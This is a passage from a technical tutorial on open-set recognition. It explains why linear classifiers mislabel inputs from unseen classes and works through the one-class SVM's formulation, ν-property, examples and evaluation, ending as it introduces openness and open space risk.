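# Open-set recognition and support estimation for detecting inputs from unknown classes

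## What a classifier does with an input from a class it has never seen

Open-set recognition is the task of assigning inputs to classes learned from examples while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. This task is common in computer vision. A biologist may want a program to pick out one species of fish from everything else that passes a camera, and a security system has to distinguish one person from every possible impostor. A standard classifier cannot reject inputs. It divides the space of all possible inputs among the classes it has learned, so it assigns every input to one of them, even when none fits.

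*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) uses a drawing to show how a classifier can assign a known label to an input from an unknown class. The classifier has learned to separate dogs from frogs and birds with a single straight boundary. A raccoon resembles none of the training pictures, but it falls on the dogs' side of the boundary, well beyond the dogs, so the classifier labels it "dog".

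### The plane, the margin and the kernel

A recognition program turns each image into a feature vector, a list of *d* numbers that fixes a point in *d*-dimensional space. In one experiment, Scheirer and colleagues described the edge directions in each part of an image with 3,780 numbers. A linear classifier then computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where the weight vector w and the offset b come from training, and labels the image "dog" if the score is positive. The points with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface of *d* − 1 dimensions at right angles to w. The points on each side of it form a half-space, which extends infinitely far from the hyperplane.

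If we start from any dog x and move away from the plane along w, the score becomes f(x + tw) = f(x) + t‖w‖², which grows without limit as t grows. Anyone who reads a high score as confidence will therefore be most confident, in that direction, about the inputs least like anything in the training data.

Many planes may separate the same two classes. The support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the widest margin, the distance between the plane and the nearest training points. With y = +1 for the dogs and y = −1 for the other animals, the SVM minimises ½‖w‖² subject to the constraint y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point. The gap between the two classes is then 2/‖w‖ wide, so the shortest w gives the widest gap. If no plane separates the classes cleanly, each point gets a slack variable, the amount by which it may fall short of the constraint, and the SVM adds the sum of the slacks,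 times a constant, to the quantity it minimises.

A wide margin between the classes is sensible because a new dog that differs a little from the old ones will still fall on the right side. But the conditions apply only to training points, so they don't limit how far the dog region extends beyond the known dogs. Adding more known classes does not fix this. Scheirer and colleagues point out that a single extra training example can rotate the plane, and that the plane then shifts most in regions far from the data. If it rotates by five degrees, it moves by less than a tenth of a unit at a distance of one unit from the pivot, and by almost nine units at a distance of a hundred. The label of a distant input can therefore depend on which examples happened to be in the training sample.

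SVMs can also draw curved boundaries. In the solution, w is a weighted sum of training points, with zero weight for every point beyond the margin. The points with non-zero weights are the support vectors, and they alone determine the plane. When we substitute this sum for w, the score depends on the data only through inner products xᵢ·x. We can then replace each inner product with a kernel, a function k(x, y) = Φ(x)·Φ(y) that gives the inner product of two inputs after a map Φ sends them to another space, without computing Φ. For example, if the inputs are two-dimensional and k(x, y) = (x·y)², expanding the square shows that Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). A flat plane in that three-dimensional space can be a circle in the original two dimensions.

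The most important kernel in what follows is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), also called the radial basis function (RBF) kernel. It equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as inputs get farther apart, at a rate set by the width c. When a method uses a kernel, "input space" means the space before the map and "feature space" means the space after it. The two spaces are the same for the linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y.

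### Closed sets and open sets

A known class has labelled training examples. An unknown class has none but may appear when the classifier is in use. A test is closed-set if every input belongs to a known class, and open-set if some inputs belong to unknown classes. In the drawing, dogs, frogs and birds are known classes, and the raccoon belongs to an unknown class.

Collecting examples of other classes can partly close the set for a narrow application, and builders of object detectors do train on very large numbers of "negative" images, those without the object they want. The difficulty is more the variety of negatives than their quantity, since a sample of frogs and birds gives little information about where raccoons will fall. Scheirer and colleagues quote Zhou and Huang's adaptation of Tolstoy, "each negative example is negative in its own way".

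Testing has the same difficulty, because nobody can test on classes that nobody has thought of. Experimenters instead take a dataset with known classes, withhold some of them from training and include them in the test. The withheld classes are unknown to the classifier but not to the experimenters. Every performance figure in this literature therefore depends on the assumption that the withheld classes are representative of the unknown classes the classifier will meet in use.

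### Three reasons to reject an input

A classifier may do well to withhold its answer when an input is ambiguous between two known classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for this case, which is to reject the input if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version of the problem in which mistakes and rejections each carry a penalty, and the penalties determine the threshold. If the penalty for a wrong label is ten times that for a rejection, the classifier should answer only when the chance of error is below one in ten, so the threshold is 0.9. If the probabilities are exact, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of rejection.

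Chow's rule does not reject the raccoon. The probabilities it compares belong to the known classes and add up to one, which leaves none for an unknown class. If we turn the SVM's score into a probability in the usual way, with a curve that climbs towards 1 as the score rises, the raccoon gets a probability close to 1 of being a dog, because it lies far out on the dogs' side of the plane. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) therefore count classification with a reject option as a closed-set task in their survey, *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*. The rule can still catch an unknown input that happens to land close to the plane, as the owl does in Scheirer and colleagues' drawing.

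An input may also be a rare member of a known class, such as a hairless dog photographed from above. It is not ambiguous, since it looks no more like a frog than other dogs do, but few training examples lie near it. Methods that learn the region where the training data lie, such as the one-class SVM, reject such inputs by design. *Support Vector Novelty Detection* (Weinstein, 2009) reproduces an example from the original work on the one-class SVM, in which researchers ranked handwritten digits from the US Postal Service by how far each fell outside the learned region. The twenty most extreme were mostly atypical or mislabelled, but none came from a new class.

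Or the input may belong to no known class, like the raccoon, and this is the case that concerns open-set recognition. A method that measures only distance from the training data, or the density of the data around a point, can give a rare dog and a raccoon the same high novelty score, even though only the raccoon should be rejected. If their scores overlap, no threshold can separate them without a better description of the images.

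### Neighbouring tasks and their names

Several research fields study inputs that do not fit the training data, and their names overlap. The most useful way to tell them apart is by what is available in training and what the method must output. The table follows the distinctions made by Geng and colleagues and by a later survey, *Managing the unknown* (Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues, 2023).

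| Task | Available in training | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with a reject option | Labelled examples of the known classes | A known class, or no decision |
| Anomaly detection | Examples that may already contain anomalies | Anomalous or normal |
| Novelty detection | Clean examples, usually without class labels | Novel or not |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled examples of the known classes | A known class, or "unknown" |
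| Out-of-distribution detection | One whole dataset; for some methods, also examples from outside it | Inside or outside the training distribution |
| Zero-shot learning | Labelled examples of the known classes, plus descriptions of the unseen ones | The name of the unseen class |

Open-set recognition thus requires more than novelty detection, because the system must also tell the known classes apart. A system that flags every raccoon as unknown but confuses dogs with frogs succeeds only at novelty detection. Open-set recognition differs from out-of-distribution detection partly by convention. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues observe that open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes, whereas out-of-distribution researchers keep a dataset whole and take the unknown inputs from other datasets. Splitting one dataset tends to make the test harder, because the unknown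 images share the camera, framing and general subject of the known ones.

Authors do not always use these labels in the same way. Weinstein defines novelty detection as finding the outliers in a group or stream of data, which Barcina-Blanco and colleagues would call anomaly detection. "One-class classification", the name for training on examples of a single class, covers more than one category in the table. *One-class Classification*, a page from Delft University of Technology, lists among its uses monitoring machines for faults, detecting outliers and working with medical data in which one class is poorly sampled. It is safer to check what data a method was trained on than to rely on its label.

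### How to measure success

Suppose the task is to accept one class, the positives, and reject everything else, the negatives. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the classifier accepts. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are positive. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct.

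Accuracy is misleading when negatives vastly outnumber positives, as they do in most open-set problems. Scheirer and colleagues give the example of a classifier that finds 1 of 100 positives and wrongly accepts none of 100,000 negatives. It gets 100,001 of 100,100 decisions right, so it is 99.9% accurate even though it rejects all but one input. Its recall is only 1%, while its precision is 100% because that one input was a positive. They therefore prefer the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two terms, so the F-measure here is about 2%.

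The F-measure also has a weakness, because it uses precision, which depends on the mix of positives and negatives in the test. Take a classifier with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. On 100 positives and 100 negatives, it accepts 90 positives and 1 negative, for a precision of 99%. On 100 positives and 100,000 negatives, the same classifier accepts 90 positives and 1,000 negatives, and its precision drops to 8%. F-measures from tests with different proportions of negatives are therefore not comparable. An F-measure also describes only one setting of the threshold.

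Most later work on images instead reports the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from its strictest to its loosest setting. Work on unknown classes usually counts the unknown inputs as the positives, the reverse of Scheirer and colleagues' convention. The AUROC is then the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher novelty score than a random known one. If three known inputs score 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and two unknown ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unknown input has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A score that ignores the input gives an AUROC of 50%, which is chance level.

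The AUROC does not depend on the ratio of known to unknown inputs, and it stays the same if we swap which side counts as positive and reverse the score. It does not evaluate the choice of threshold, which whoever deploys a detector normally has to make without any examples of the unknown classes. A high AUROC does not guarantee that this choice will be good. The AUROC also does not measure how accurately the classifier tells the known classes apart, which an open-set system has to do too.

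### From 1963 to 2012

The two approaches developed separately. In 1963 Vladimir Vapnik and Aleksandr Lerner described a set of unlabelled points with a plane separating them from the origin. A plane in the original space describes a cloud of data only crudely, and the idea became much more useful once kernels made curved regions possible. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik brought kernels to margin classifiers in 1992. *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, a 1999 Microsoft technical report by Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, combined the two ideas in what became the one-class SVM. The same group presented a conference version, *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (1999), and published the full article in *Neural Computation* in 2001, with Schölkopf as first author. They aimed to find a simple region such that a new point from the same distribution falls outside it with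 no more than a chosen probability. This aim does not involve labels or other classes. Chen, Zhou and Huang applied the method to image retrieval in 2001, which Scheirer and colleagues describe as its first use in computer vision.

Open-set recognition grew out of tests of face recognition systems. These systems compare a new photograph, the probe, with a gallery of enrolled people, but the person in the photograph may not be enrolled. In 2005, Phillips, Grother and Micheals described a test procedure for this case that counts the best match only if its score reaches a threshold. The same year, Li and Wechsler defined open-set recognition by the assumption that "not all the probes have mates in the gallery" and proposed a nearest-neighbour method with a reject option. This work established how to score a system on unknown people, but not what a learning algorithm should minimise to do well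 on them. In 2012, Scheirer and colleagues defined that objective as the usual penalty for errors on the training data plus a second penalty for giving a known label to regions far from any of that data.

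## Estimating where the training data lie: the one-class support vector machine

A one-class support vector machine learns a region of input space from unlabeled examples. It accepts inputs inside the region and rejects those outside. Such a region could prevent the mistake with the raccoon, because an input would have to lie near the known dogs to count as a dog.

### Support and minimum-volume sets

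We assume that the training points are drawn independently from one probability distribution P. The support of P is the smallest closed region that contains all of its probability. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, its support is that interval, and any input outside it must come from a different distribution. But a normal distribution gives some probability to every interval on the number line, so its support is the whole line and can't be used to rule out any input.

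A useful region therefore has to leave out a little of the probability. The minimum-volume set of mass α is the smallest region that holds at least a share α of it. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015), in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation*, write it as the solution of a constrained problem:

minimise μ(G) subject to P(G) ≥ α,

where μ(G) is the volume of the region G, which means length in one dimension and area in two. For a standard normal distribution and α = 0.95, the solution is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96, with a length of 3.92. The half-line above −1.645 also holds 95% of the probability, but its length is infinite.

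If P has a density h, the minimum-volume set consists of the points where h is at least some level τ. Suppose a region included a low-density patch and left out a high-density one. Swapping a piece of the first for an equally probable piece of the second would preserve the region's probability and reduce its volume, because the same probability takes up less volume where the density is higher. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017), which traces the idea to work by Einmahl and Mason in 1992 and Polonik in 1997, gives conditions under which the set is unique, apart from differences of zero volume. Flat stretches in the density can break this uniqueness. Under the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, for example, every subset of length 0.95 is a minimum-volume set for probability 0.95.

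When the parameter ν is above zero, the method of Schölkopf and colleagues estimates a region that holds about 1 − ν of the probability. Its natural target is therefore the minimum-volume set of mass 1 − ν, rather than the full support that their paper's title refers to.

### Why estimate a region and not a density

One way to find this set is to estimate the density and keep the points where it exceeds a suitable level. Thomas and colleagues object that such "plug-in" estimates scale poorly with the number of dimensions, and that they describe the whole density when only one of its level sets matters. Schölkopf and colleagues appeal to Vapnik's principle that one should never solve a more general problem than the one at hand. A novelty detector only outputs yes or no, so the exact height of the density in the middle of the data doesn't matter.

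The data may not have a density. For example, if all the data lie on a curve in the plane, no density over the plane can give the curve any probability, because its area is zero. We can still ask what share of the data falls in a given region.

Density also depends on which quantity is measured. Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges spread uniformly between 1 and 2 cm. Their volumes run from 1 to 8 cm³, but not uniformly, since the density at 1 cm³ is four times that at 8 cm³. Someone looking for low density will suspect the large cubes if the records give volumes, but no cubes in particular if they give edges. A region holds the same share of the data either way: 60% of the cubes have edges between 1.2 and 1.8 cm, and the same cubes fill the corresponding range of volumes. Schölkopf and colleagues consider this an advantage of working with regions, though they concede that many regions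 hold the required share of the data and that their choice among these depends on the kernel.

The method must restrict the shape of the region. Otherwise, the smallest region that contains all the training points is the set of those points itself, which has zero volume and would reject every new dog. The one-class SVM allows only regions that a hyperplane can cut out in feature space, and it penalizes hyperplanes with long weight vectors.

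### Separating the data from the origin

Let x₁, …, x_ℓ be the training points, and let Φ be the map that belongs to the chosen kernel. The method looks for the hyperplane that separates the mapped points from the origin of the feature space with the largest margin:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

As before, w is perpendicular to the plane. The plane consists of the points z with w·z = ρ, so the offset ρ puts it at a distance of ρ/‖w‖ from the origin. Each ξᵢ is the slack of one training point. The user picks ν, with 0 < ν ≤ 1, to set the penalty on slack. A small ν heavily penalizes leaving training points on the wrong side.

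A two-class SVM separates two classes of examples with a plane. The one-class SVM separates its single class from the origin instead, which amounts to assuming that novel inputs lie around the origin. Because of the term −ρ, minimizing the objective moves the plane away from the origin. If we ignore slack and write m for the plane's distance from the origin, ρ/‖w‖, the objective becomes ½‖w‖² − m‖w‖. For a fixed m, its minimum is −½m², at ‖w‖ = m, so the plane with the largest m minimizes the objective.

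For a new input x, the decision function is

f(x) = sgn(w·Φ(x) − ρ),

where sgn is +1 for a number that is zero or positive and −1 for a negative one. The classifier accepts x at +1 and rejects it at −1.

Schölkopf and colleagues suggest two reasons why work on Vapnik and Lerner's original version stopped for more than three decades: the boundary had to be a plane in input space, and the procedure could not handle outliers. The method fails when the data points surround the origin, because no plane can separate all of them from it.

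Slack variables handle the outliers, and the Gaussian kernel ensures that a plane can separate the mapped training points from the origin, wherever the points lie in input space. Each mapped point has length 1 because k(x, x) = 1, and the angle between any two is less than 90° because k(x, y) is always positive. If w is the sum of all the mapped training points, its inner product with Φ(xⱼ) is Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). This sum is at least 1 because one of its terms is k(xⱼ, xⱼ) = 1 and the others are positive. All the mapped training points therefore lie on or beyond the plane w·z = 1, while the origin, where w·z = 0, lies on the near side.

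The mapped inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the plane cuts a cap off it. The inputs that map into the cap can form one curved region in input space or several disconnected ones.

### From the primal problem to the dual

Nobody can compute w directly when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the Gaussian kernel. The standard way around this introduces a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint on the plane and a multiplier βᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivatives of the resulting expression to zero gives one condition for each kind of variable:

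- for w: w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ)
- for ξᵢ: αᵢ = 1/(νℓ) − βᵢ
- for ρ: Σᵢ αᵢ = 1

Because βᵢ cannot be negative, no weight αᵢ can exceed 1/(νℓ). Substituting these conditions back into the problem leaves the dual, in which the data appear only through the kernel:

minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

The double sum equals ‖w‖², and w is a weighted average of the mapped points. The dual therefore finds the weighted average closest to the origin, with a cap on the weight of any one point. Two similar points have a large k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so giving weight to both adds more to the sum than giving the same weights to two dissimilar points. The solution therefore puts more weight on points with few close neighbours, which tend to lie at the edge of the data, and often none on points in the middle. The points with positive weight are the support vectors.

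The decision function becomes

f(x) = sgn(Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ).

The sum is a weighted similarity between x and the support vectors, and the threshold ρ is the lowest similarity that the classifier accepts. Any training point with a weight strictly between 0 and the cap lies on the plane, so computing the sum at such a point gives ρ. As Weinstein points out, the solution therefore determines the threshold, which needs no separate tuning.

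At ν = 1 the cap on each weight is 1/ℓ, so the ℓ weights, which add up to 1, must all equal 1/ℓ. The sum becomes the average of ℓ Gaussian bumps, one over each training point. Apart from a constant factor, this is the Parzen window estimate, a standard estimate of the density. Below ν = 1 the sum may include only some of the training points, so evaluating it takes less computation. As ν approaches 0, the cap rises without limit, and so does the penalty for leaving a point outside.

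### What ν controls

Call a training point an outlier if it falls strictly outside the learned region. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, whenever ρ is not zero,

share of outliers ≤ ν ≤ share of support vectors.

Both halves of this ν-property follow from the cap on the weights, αᵢ ≤ 1/(νℓ). An outlier has positive slack, ξᵢ > 0. At the optimum, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality, so βᵢ = 0 for an outlier and its weight αᵢ is exactly 1/(νℓ). Since the weights sum to 1, there can be at most νℓ outliers. Only support vectors have nonzero weight, and each weight is at most 1/(νℓ), so at least νℓ of them are needed to reach a sum of 1. With 1,000 training points and ν = 0.05, the cap is 0.02, so there are at most 50 outliers and at least 50 support vectors.

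The parameter came from an earlier paper by the same group, *New Support Vector Algorithms*. Schölkopf, Smola and colleagues had used it there in regression and classification to control the number of support vectors and eliminate another free parameter.

As the training set grows, both shares converge to ν, provided that P puts no probability on single points and that the kernel is analytic (smooth enough to equal its own power series) and not constant. On small samples the gap can be wide. Schölkopf and colleagues report these results for two-dimensional toy data:

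| Toy data | ν | Kernel width c | Outliers | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cloud of points | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43% | 54% |
| Cloud plus a few points in a corner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 59% |
| Cloud plus a few points in a corner | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3% | 24% |
| Cloud plus a few points in a corner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 38% | 65% |

In every row, ν lies between the two shares, as the theorem requires. The corner points had almost no influence on the region when ν was 0.5 and the kernel width was 0.5. They did affect it when ν was lowered to 0.1, and also when ν stayed at 0.5 and the kernel was narrowed. Whether a small, isolated group counts as noise or as part of the class therefore depends on ν and the kernel width, both of which the user chooses.

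The cap on each point's weight also limits the damage that a bad training point can do. Schölkopf and colleagues show that small movements of an outlier in the direction of w leave the plane unchanged. The outlier already has the greatest weight allowed, so moving it further out does not increase its influence.

### Three points on a line

To see the effect of the cap, suppose the training points are 0, 1 and 4 and the kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²). The similarity of 0 and 1 is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368. The similarity of 1 and 4 is e⁻⁹, about 0.0001, and that of 0 and 4 is even smaller, so we can treat both as zero.

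Suppose first that no weight reaches the cap. If all three weights are positive, all three points lie on the plane, and each has a score of exactly ρ. The points 0 and 1 have the same weight a by symmetry, and the point 4 has a weight b. Their scores give

1.368a = ρ and b = ρ, with 2a + b = 1.

The solution is a = 0.297 and b = ρ = 0.406. The isolated point gets the largest weight because no neighbour contributes to its score.

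This solution holds as long as the cap, here 1/(3ν), is at least 0.406, which is true for ν up to about 0.82. At ν = 2/3, for instance, the cap is 0.5. The isolated training point 4 scores exactly the threshold, so it is just inside the region. The classifier also accepts an input at 0.5, which scores 0.463, but it rejects inputs at 3.9 and 4.1, the latter of which scores 0.402. The region consists of the interval from 0 to 1 and, to within a thousandth of a unit, the single point 4.

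At ν = 0.9 the cap falls to 1/2.7 = 0.370, which is below the previous weight of the point 4, so that weight drops to 0.370. The other two points share the remaining 0.630, or 0.315 each. Those two points still lie on the plane, so ρ = 1.368 × 0.315 = 0.431. The point 4 scores 0.370, and the classifier rejects it with a slack of 0.060. One point in three is now an outlier and all three are support vectors, which agrees with the ν-property, since 33% ≤ 90% ≤ 100%. But excluding a third of the data required a ν above 0.82, so on a sample this small ν is a poor guide to how many points the method will leave out.

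### Enclosing the data in a ball

Tax and Duin reached a closely related method from a different picture. Their support vector data description looks for the smallest ball that encloses most of the mapped training points. In the notation that Schölkopf and colleagues use, c is the centre of the ball and R its radius, and the problem is to

minimise R² + (1/(νℓ)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

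The dual again has weights between 0 and 1/(νℓ) that add up to 1, and it minimises

Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ).

If k(x, x) has the same value for every input, the second sum is constant because the weights add up to 1. The remaining term is twice the one-class SVM's objective, so the two methods find the same weights. They also accept the same inputs. The squared distance from Φ(x) to the centre is k(x, x) − 2Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + ‖c‖². Only the middle term varies with x, so an input is closer to the centre exactly when its score is higher.

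Any kernel that depends only on x − y, such as the Gaussian kernel, meets this condition. The mapped inputs then all lie on one sphere, and a ball cuts the same kind of cap from that sphere as a plane does.

With the linear kernel, the methods accept different regions. For the points 1, 2 and 5 on a line, with no slack allowed, the one-class SVM accepts every number from 1 upwards, while the smallest ball is the interval from 1 to 5. A linear one-class SVM therefore has the same defect as a linear classifier, an unbounded region, and only a suitable kernel removes it.

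The ball also helps explain why a few training points can describe a region in an infinite-dimensional space. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) cites a 2002 result by Bădoiu, Har-Peled and Indyk. For any set of points, in any number of dimensions, some subset of about 1/ε of them determines the smallest enclosing ball to within a factor of 1 + ε in radius. Getting within 10% of the smallest radius therefore takes on the order of ten points.

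### What the generalisation theorem bounds

The ν-property applies to the training points, but a region that fits them closely could still reject most new inputs from the same class. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the probability that a new point drawn from P falls outside the region by more than a set margin.

The bound is a fraction with the number of training points, ℓ, in the denominator. One term in the numerator measures how many distinguishable functions the method could have chosen from, which depends on the length of w relative to the margin. A shorter w means fewer such functions and less risk of overfitting. Another term grows with the total slack, so the guarantee weakens if many training points fall far outside the estimated region. The number of input dimensions does not appear directly in the bound, which is why the method might work for "high-dimensional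 distributions".

The theorem applies to a somewhat larger region than the one the algorithm returns, because a new point counts as outside only if its score falls below the threshold by the set margin. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the threshold to a fraction of ρ when applying the method to new data, but they consider more specific advice premature. Their proof also assumes a threshold fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm computes ρ from the data. They leave extending the proof to that case for later work.

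This result applies only to new data from the training distribution P. It does not limit how often inputs from unknown classes fall inside the region, because P contains no information about them. A region covering the whole input space would satisfy the bound, since no dog would fall outside it, but it would also accept every raccoon. The one-class SVM avoids this extreme because it also looks for a small region, but "small" refers to the kernel's feature space. Whether such a region excludes raccoons depends on where raccoons lie. Lowering the threshold in line with the theorem enlarges the region and can only increase the number of unknown inputs it accepts.

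### How close the region comes to the minimum-volume set

Vert and Vert showed that, for a version of the method with a well-chosen kernel width, the region approaches the minimum-volume set as the data accumulate. In their result, as Thomas and colleagues present it, the learned function converges to a truncated copy of the density, which is proportional to the density below a certain level and constant above it. The function can therefore recover the density's outer contours but not its peaks, in keeping with Vapnik's principle.

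The method works less well on finite samples. Thomas and colleagues simulated data from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and tried to recover the minimum-volume set of mass 0.95. With ν set low enough to keep at least 95% of the sample inside, they found no kernel width that gave a good approximation. With 1,000 points and ν = 0.4, the learned region was far too small, but the contours of the learned function followed the tail of the distribution well.

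Based on this observation, they train with a large ν and then replace the resulting threshold with a lower one, chosen so that 95% of a held-out sample falls inside the region. They repeat this over several random splits and combine the results. In their simulations this procedure did better than the standard one. It also produces nested regions, so that the 90% region lies inside the 95% region. The original method does not ensure this because each ν requires a new optimisation, and an input that a strict setting accepts may fall outside the region for a looser one.

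Their procedure uses ν to control the shape of the function and the threshold to control the share of data accepted. It follows the advice of Schölkopf and colleagues to use a lower threshold, but sets that threshold from data instead of a bound. It cannot easily choose the kernel width for images, because it compares widths by the volume of the resulting regions, and Thomas and colleagues would limit such criteria to about ten dimensions.

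### A detector for handwritten zeros

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the method on the US Postal Service digits, which are images of 16 × 16 pixels, so each gives a vector of 256 numbers. In the experiment closest to open-set recognition, from their 1999 technical report, they trained a one-class SVM on zeros only and then applied it to test images of all ten digits.

| ν | Test zeros accepted | Other digits accepted |
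|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 0% |
| 5% | 91% | 7% |

The method was trained only on zeros, and at ν = 5% it rejected 93% of the other digits. This is good evidence that a region learned from one class can exclude others without any examples of them. However, this was an easy case, because the images are small and were already scaled to a standard size, and a zero has an open centre that most other digits lack.

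At ν = 5% the method rejected 9% of the test zeros, and at ν = 50% it rejected 56%. In the abstract of their 1999 report, Schölkopf and colleagues describe a region for which the probability that a test point falls outside "is bounded by" ν. The abstract of their 2001 journal article uses "equals" instead. Neither wording fits the results on the zeros. The ν-property limits the share of training points outside the region for any sample, but it holds for new points only in the limit of infinite data. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, in the manual of the widely used scikit-learn library, nevertheless explains ν as the probability that a new, regular observation falls outside the frontier. A user who sets ν to 5% on that basis may get nearly twice as many false alarms as planned.

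Part of the excess may come from the data. The standard test set contains 359 zeros, so if the true rate were 5%, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by only about one percentage point. But Schölkopf and colleagues note in their conference paper that the test set was known to contain badly segmented and mislabelled digits. If its zeros are messier than the training zeros, they do not come from the same distribution, and neither the theorem nor the ν-property applies to them.

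A detector that rejects 93% of other digits can still raise mostly false alarms, because precision depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are not zeros. At ν = 5%, the detector flags 93 of the 100 unknown inputs and 891 (9%) of the 9,900 zeros. Only about 9% of its 984 alarms are correct.

The stricter setting does worse on this measure, even though it lets no other digit through. At ν = 50% the detector flags all 100 unknown inputs and 5,544 zeros, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. When unknown inputs are rare, whether anyone can act on a detector's alarms depends largely on how often it rejects known inputs. The one-class SVM sets its threshold without any information about the share of unknown inputs.

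### Finding mislabelled digits

The ranking of extreme digits that Weinstein reproduces comes from a different use of the method. Schölkopf and colleagues trained the one-class SVM on the test set of the same collection, with all ten digits together, and then looked for outliers among those same images.

They also added ten numbers to each image to encode its class label. Without these, a clear picture of a 4 mislabelled as a 9 would look normal, because the data contain many clear pictures of 4s. Squared distances add up across dimensions, so a difference in labels multiplies the Gaussian similarity of two images by a constant below 1. This makes the mislabelled 4 less similar to the other 4s, and its image already has little similarity to the 9s.

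Of the twenty images ranked furthest outside the region, the first, labelled 9, fell more than ten times as far below the threshold as the last, labelled 3. An inspector working down the list would have seen the strongest candidates first.

Schölkopf and colleagues judged this experiment by eye. They did not count how many mislabelled digits the collection contains, so the list gives some idea of the method's precision at the top of the ranking but not of its recall. The method could also compare each image with its label, whereas a detector of unknown classes receives inputs without labels.

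## Open-set recognition as a risk to be minimised: openness, open space risk and the 1-vs-set machine

The one-class SVM doesn't use the frogs and birds that are usually in the training set with the dogs. Scheirer and colleagues keep those examples and add a penalty for labelling regions far from the data as "dog".

### Openness

Scheirer and colleagues first propose a measure of how far a test departs from a closed set. It depends on the number of classes used in training, the number that appear in testing, and the number of target classes, which the system has to identify.

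openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Openness is 0 when the numbers of training, target and test classes are equal. Adding test or target classes raises it, and adding training classes lowers it. The square root makes openness grow gradually. Without it, openness would come close to 1 with only moderate numbers of classes.

In their face experiment, the system learns 12 people and has to identify the same 12, so the training count and the target count are both 12. With 30 people in the test, the openness is 1 − √(24/42), or 24%. With 94 people, it is 1 − √(24/106), or 52%.

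Openness is less straightforward to calculate for the object experiments. They involve 88 classes, and each classifier learns one positive class using negative examples from 30 other classes in the least open setting and 3 in the most open. Scheirer and colleagues report the openness of these settings as 42% and 82%. Each classifier has one class to identify, so the natural target count is 1, but this gives 18% and 74%. Reproducing the published figures requires counting all 88 classes as targets and leaving the positive class out of the training count, which gives 1 − √(60/176) ≈ 42% and 1 − √(6/176) ≈ 82%. Including the positive class in the training count would give 41% and 79%.

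No single classifier has to identify 88 classes, although there is some reason to count 88 targets because each class takes a turn as the positive one. The difficulty of detecting dogs does not depend on whether another classifier is trained to detect chairs.

Geng and colleagues point out that the formula can also give a negative number. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes, the openness is 1 − √(20/18), or −5%, even though the test contains five unknown classes. They argue that openness should depend only on what the classifier has learned and what it will meet, so they replace the target count with the training count:

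revised openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (training classes + testing classes))

Their example then has an openness of 11%. The object figures become 29% and 74%, while the face figures stay the same because their training and target classes are the same. Geng and colleagues call their version only relatively more reasonable and expect that other versions may be more precise.

Other researchers calculate openness differently, as a test with six known and four unknown classes shows. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) applies the original formula with the known classes as targets and obtains 13%. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* (2019) takes 1 minus the square root of the known classes' share of all test classes, which gives 23%. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (2015) defines openness as the share of all labels that are missing from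 training, which gives 40%. The choice of convention can also affect which inputs are rejected. Geng and colleagues report that the developers of the Weibull-calibrated SVM, a later method, recommend rejecting an input when its estimated probability falls below half the openness. For this test, the threshold would be 7%, 11% or 20%, depending on the convention. In real use, nobody knows the number of unknown classes, so the openness is unknown too.

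All these formulas count classes but do not account for how similar the classes are. A test with three unknown breeds of wolf may be harder for a dog recogniser than one with a hundred unknown kinds of vehicle, although its openness is lower. *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting* reports an experiment with six training classes in which the number of unknown classes was raised from 20 to 200, increasing openness from 52% to 83% by the paper's formula. Balanced accuracy, which weights known and unknown inputs equally however many there are of each, remained stable for all three methods compared.

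### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from known data open space. A classifier has no good basis for labelling a point there as a dog, so each such label carries a risk. They measure this risk as a ratio of volumes:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_{S_o} f(x) dx
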